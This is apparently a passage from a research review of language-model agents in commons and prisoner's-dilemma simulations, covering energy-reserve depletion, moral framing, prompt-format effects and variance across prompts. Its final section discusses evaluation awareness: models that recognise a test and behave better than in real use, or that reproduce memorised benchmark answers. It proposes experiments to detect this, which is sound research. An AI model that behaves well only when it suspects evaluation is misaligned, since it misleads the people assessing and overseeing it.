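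| Model | 13.75 kWh | 11.00 kWh | 10.00 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

Each figure averages ten runs. For every model, all ten runs at 10.00 kWh had a larger gap than any of the ten at 11.00 kWh. The same model could therefore look careful or reckless under the same prompt, depending on how difficult the environment was. At the lowest regrowth rate, models differed from each other by up to 0.18, while each of them did at least 0.39 worse than it had with plentiful energy.

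The agents could have kept the reserve half full with very little restraint. At the lowest rate, they needed to cut their combined use by about 1.8 kWh a night, ignoring a small amount of wear, or less than half a kWh each. Each agent could switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. Instead, 29 of the 30 runs at low reasoning effort effectively emptied the reserve. The agents then had to buy energy from the grid, more than 90% of it in the second half of the run.

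Higher reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no clear difference to the other two models. The instructions may be part of the problem, because they tell agents to limit how much of their own demand they switch off, and switching off demand is the most direct way to save the reserve. The published experiment used only one prompt, so it can't measure how much the wording contributed. A version with a different goal could test this.

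### Moral stories and the threat of elimination

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* covers nine models from 2024 and 2025 in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Some versions of the games have a neutral story. In others, cooperating means reporting earnings honestly to a business partner, respecting users' privacy or making a cleaning product without harming the environment. The table shows how often each model cooperated, with public goods contributions counted as a share of what it could give.

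| Model | Neutral story | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 8% |

On average, the moral stories raised cooperation by about 24 points. The gap between the most and least cooperative models under those stories was 68 points. The models' ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the two columns. A story can therefore have a large effect on how much models cooperate without erasing the differences between them. This is some evidence that models have lasting tendencies, though the games are similar and no base models were tested.

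A moral story can also change what a player has reason to do, even when the points at stake are the same. An agent that cares about privacy has a reason to cooperate when defecting would violate it. Cooperation was highest in most models when the other player was a partner who had signed a contract with them, and lowest in the privacy story, where the players were competitors. So the relationship between the players may matter as well as the harm.

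All nine models cooperated less when low earnings could end the simulation early. This condition changes the stakes, so a selfish agent could reasonably respond to it. In a fishery, a similar threat might lead agents to take more fish just when the stock most needs protection, but these games have no stock, so they can't test this.

The researchers separately tested three rewrites of the prompt in two selected set-ups. Across GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, cooperation changed by an average of 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4. GPT-4o's response to the moral stories was 48 points, so in these cases the content of the story mattered far more than its exact wording.

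### When formatting changes the outcome

Some changes that look trivial have very large effects. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt describes each agent as a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers presented this description as prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table, intending to keep its meaning the same.

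With GPT-5.2, cooperation was 98% with the prose version and 23% with the bullet list, a drop of 75 points (95% interval 62 to 88). The table gives the largest difference between any two versions for each model, so it shows how much wording can change a result rather than how much it typically does.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
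| Format of the player's description | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Framing of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Gemini's differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The game had a standard framing, a moral one and one that stressed risk. In three of the four models, the framing mattered much less than the format of the description.

Part of the format effect came from the models playing copies of themselves. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points in self-play, but by an average of only 27 points against four fixed strategies. The effect was also larger in self-play for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

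The effect of a small change in how an agent responds can grow over repeated rounds. Suppose two copies of an agent start by cooperating, and each then cooperates 98% of the time after the other cooperates and 5% of the time after the other defects. Over ten rounds, they will cooperate in about 92% of decisions. If a new format lowers the 98% to 90%, a drop of 8 points, the average falls by about 23 points, to 69%.

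Earlier in 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argued that researchers should repeat a simulation with different reasonable prompts and designs before drawing conclusions from it. Running the same prompt many times is no substitute. If P is the number of prompts and R the number of runs with each, the variance of the average result is

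σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(run)/(P × R).

If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between prompts and 50 points between runs of the same prompt, 15 runs with one prompt give a standard error of about 24 points, while one run with each of 15 prompts gives about 14. GovSim's original scores came from five runs in each of three settings, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would do with another description of the same lake.

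### Recognising the game and noticing the test

A model can respond to wording without recognising the game or suspecting a test. It might also recognise a prisoner's dilemma in a real business negotiation, with no reason to suspect a test. Evaluation awareness is the separate ability to tell that a situation is a test, and it could lead a model to behave better than it would in real use.

*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) offers some evidence on recognition. Robinson and Burden had Llama-3.3-70B write 100 stories about a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for each combination of topic, world (real or imaginary), and relationship between the players. Llama, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then chose between two actions. Each story appeared twice, with the action labels swapped, to guard against a preference for one label.

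GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of decisions and with enemies in 44%. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, its cooperation fell from 98% to 37% when the setting changed from the real world to an imaginary one. Averaged across all stories, the most and least cooperative of the three models differed by only about 12 points.

The models often recognised the game in their written reasoning, but their decisions varied just as much with the story even when they explicitly called the game a prisoner's dilemma. However, the stories described the outcomes in words instead of points, so the stakes may have differed between stories, and a model that expects an ally to cooperate may not be misunderstanding the game.

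Recognition could matter more in GovSim, which has been public since 2024. A newer model might have been trained on text saying that five fishers should each take 10 tons from a full lake, and repeat that answer without calculating it. Changing the growth rate would reveal this. If the remaining fish grew by half each month instead of doubling, the group could sustainably take only about 33 tons from a full lake. Five agents who still took 10 tons each would empty it in the third month, while agents who calculated the limit from the new growth rate would take less.

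The resource experiments described here provide no direct evidence on evaluation awareness. The GovSim relationship study and the energy study didn't measure whether agents suspected a test. Montero-Porras and colleagues told every model that it was taking part in a behavioural experiment, so they can't show whether a model would have noticed by itself or whether noticing would have changed how much it took. Their results show that wording can matter when all the models have the same information about being tested.

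Researchers could tell every agent that the lake is simulated, and tell only some that their choices will be used to judge the model. If those agents caught less with the same rules and the same stock, the difference would be evidence that expecting to be judged makes them more restrained. Telling some agents that the lake is simulated and others that it is real would not isolate this effect. Real fish give an agent a reason to be careful that simulated fish do not, so a difference could reflect concern for the consequences as well as a wish to look good in a test.
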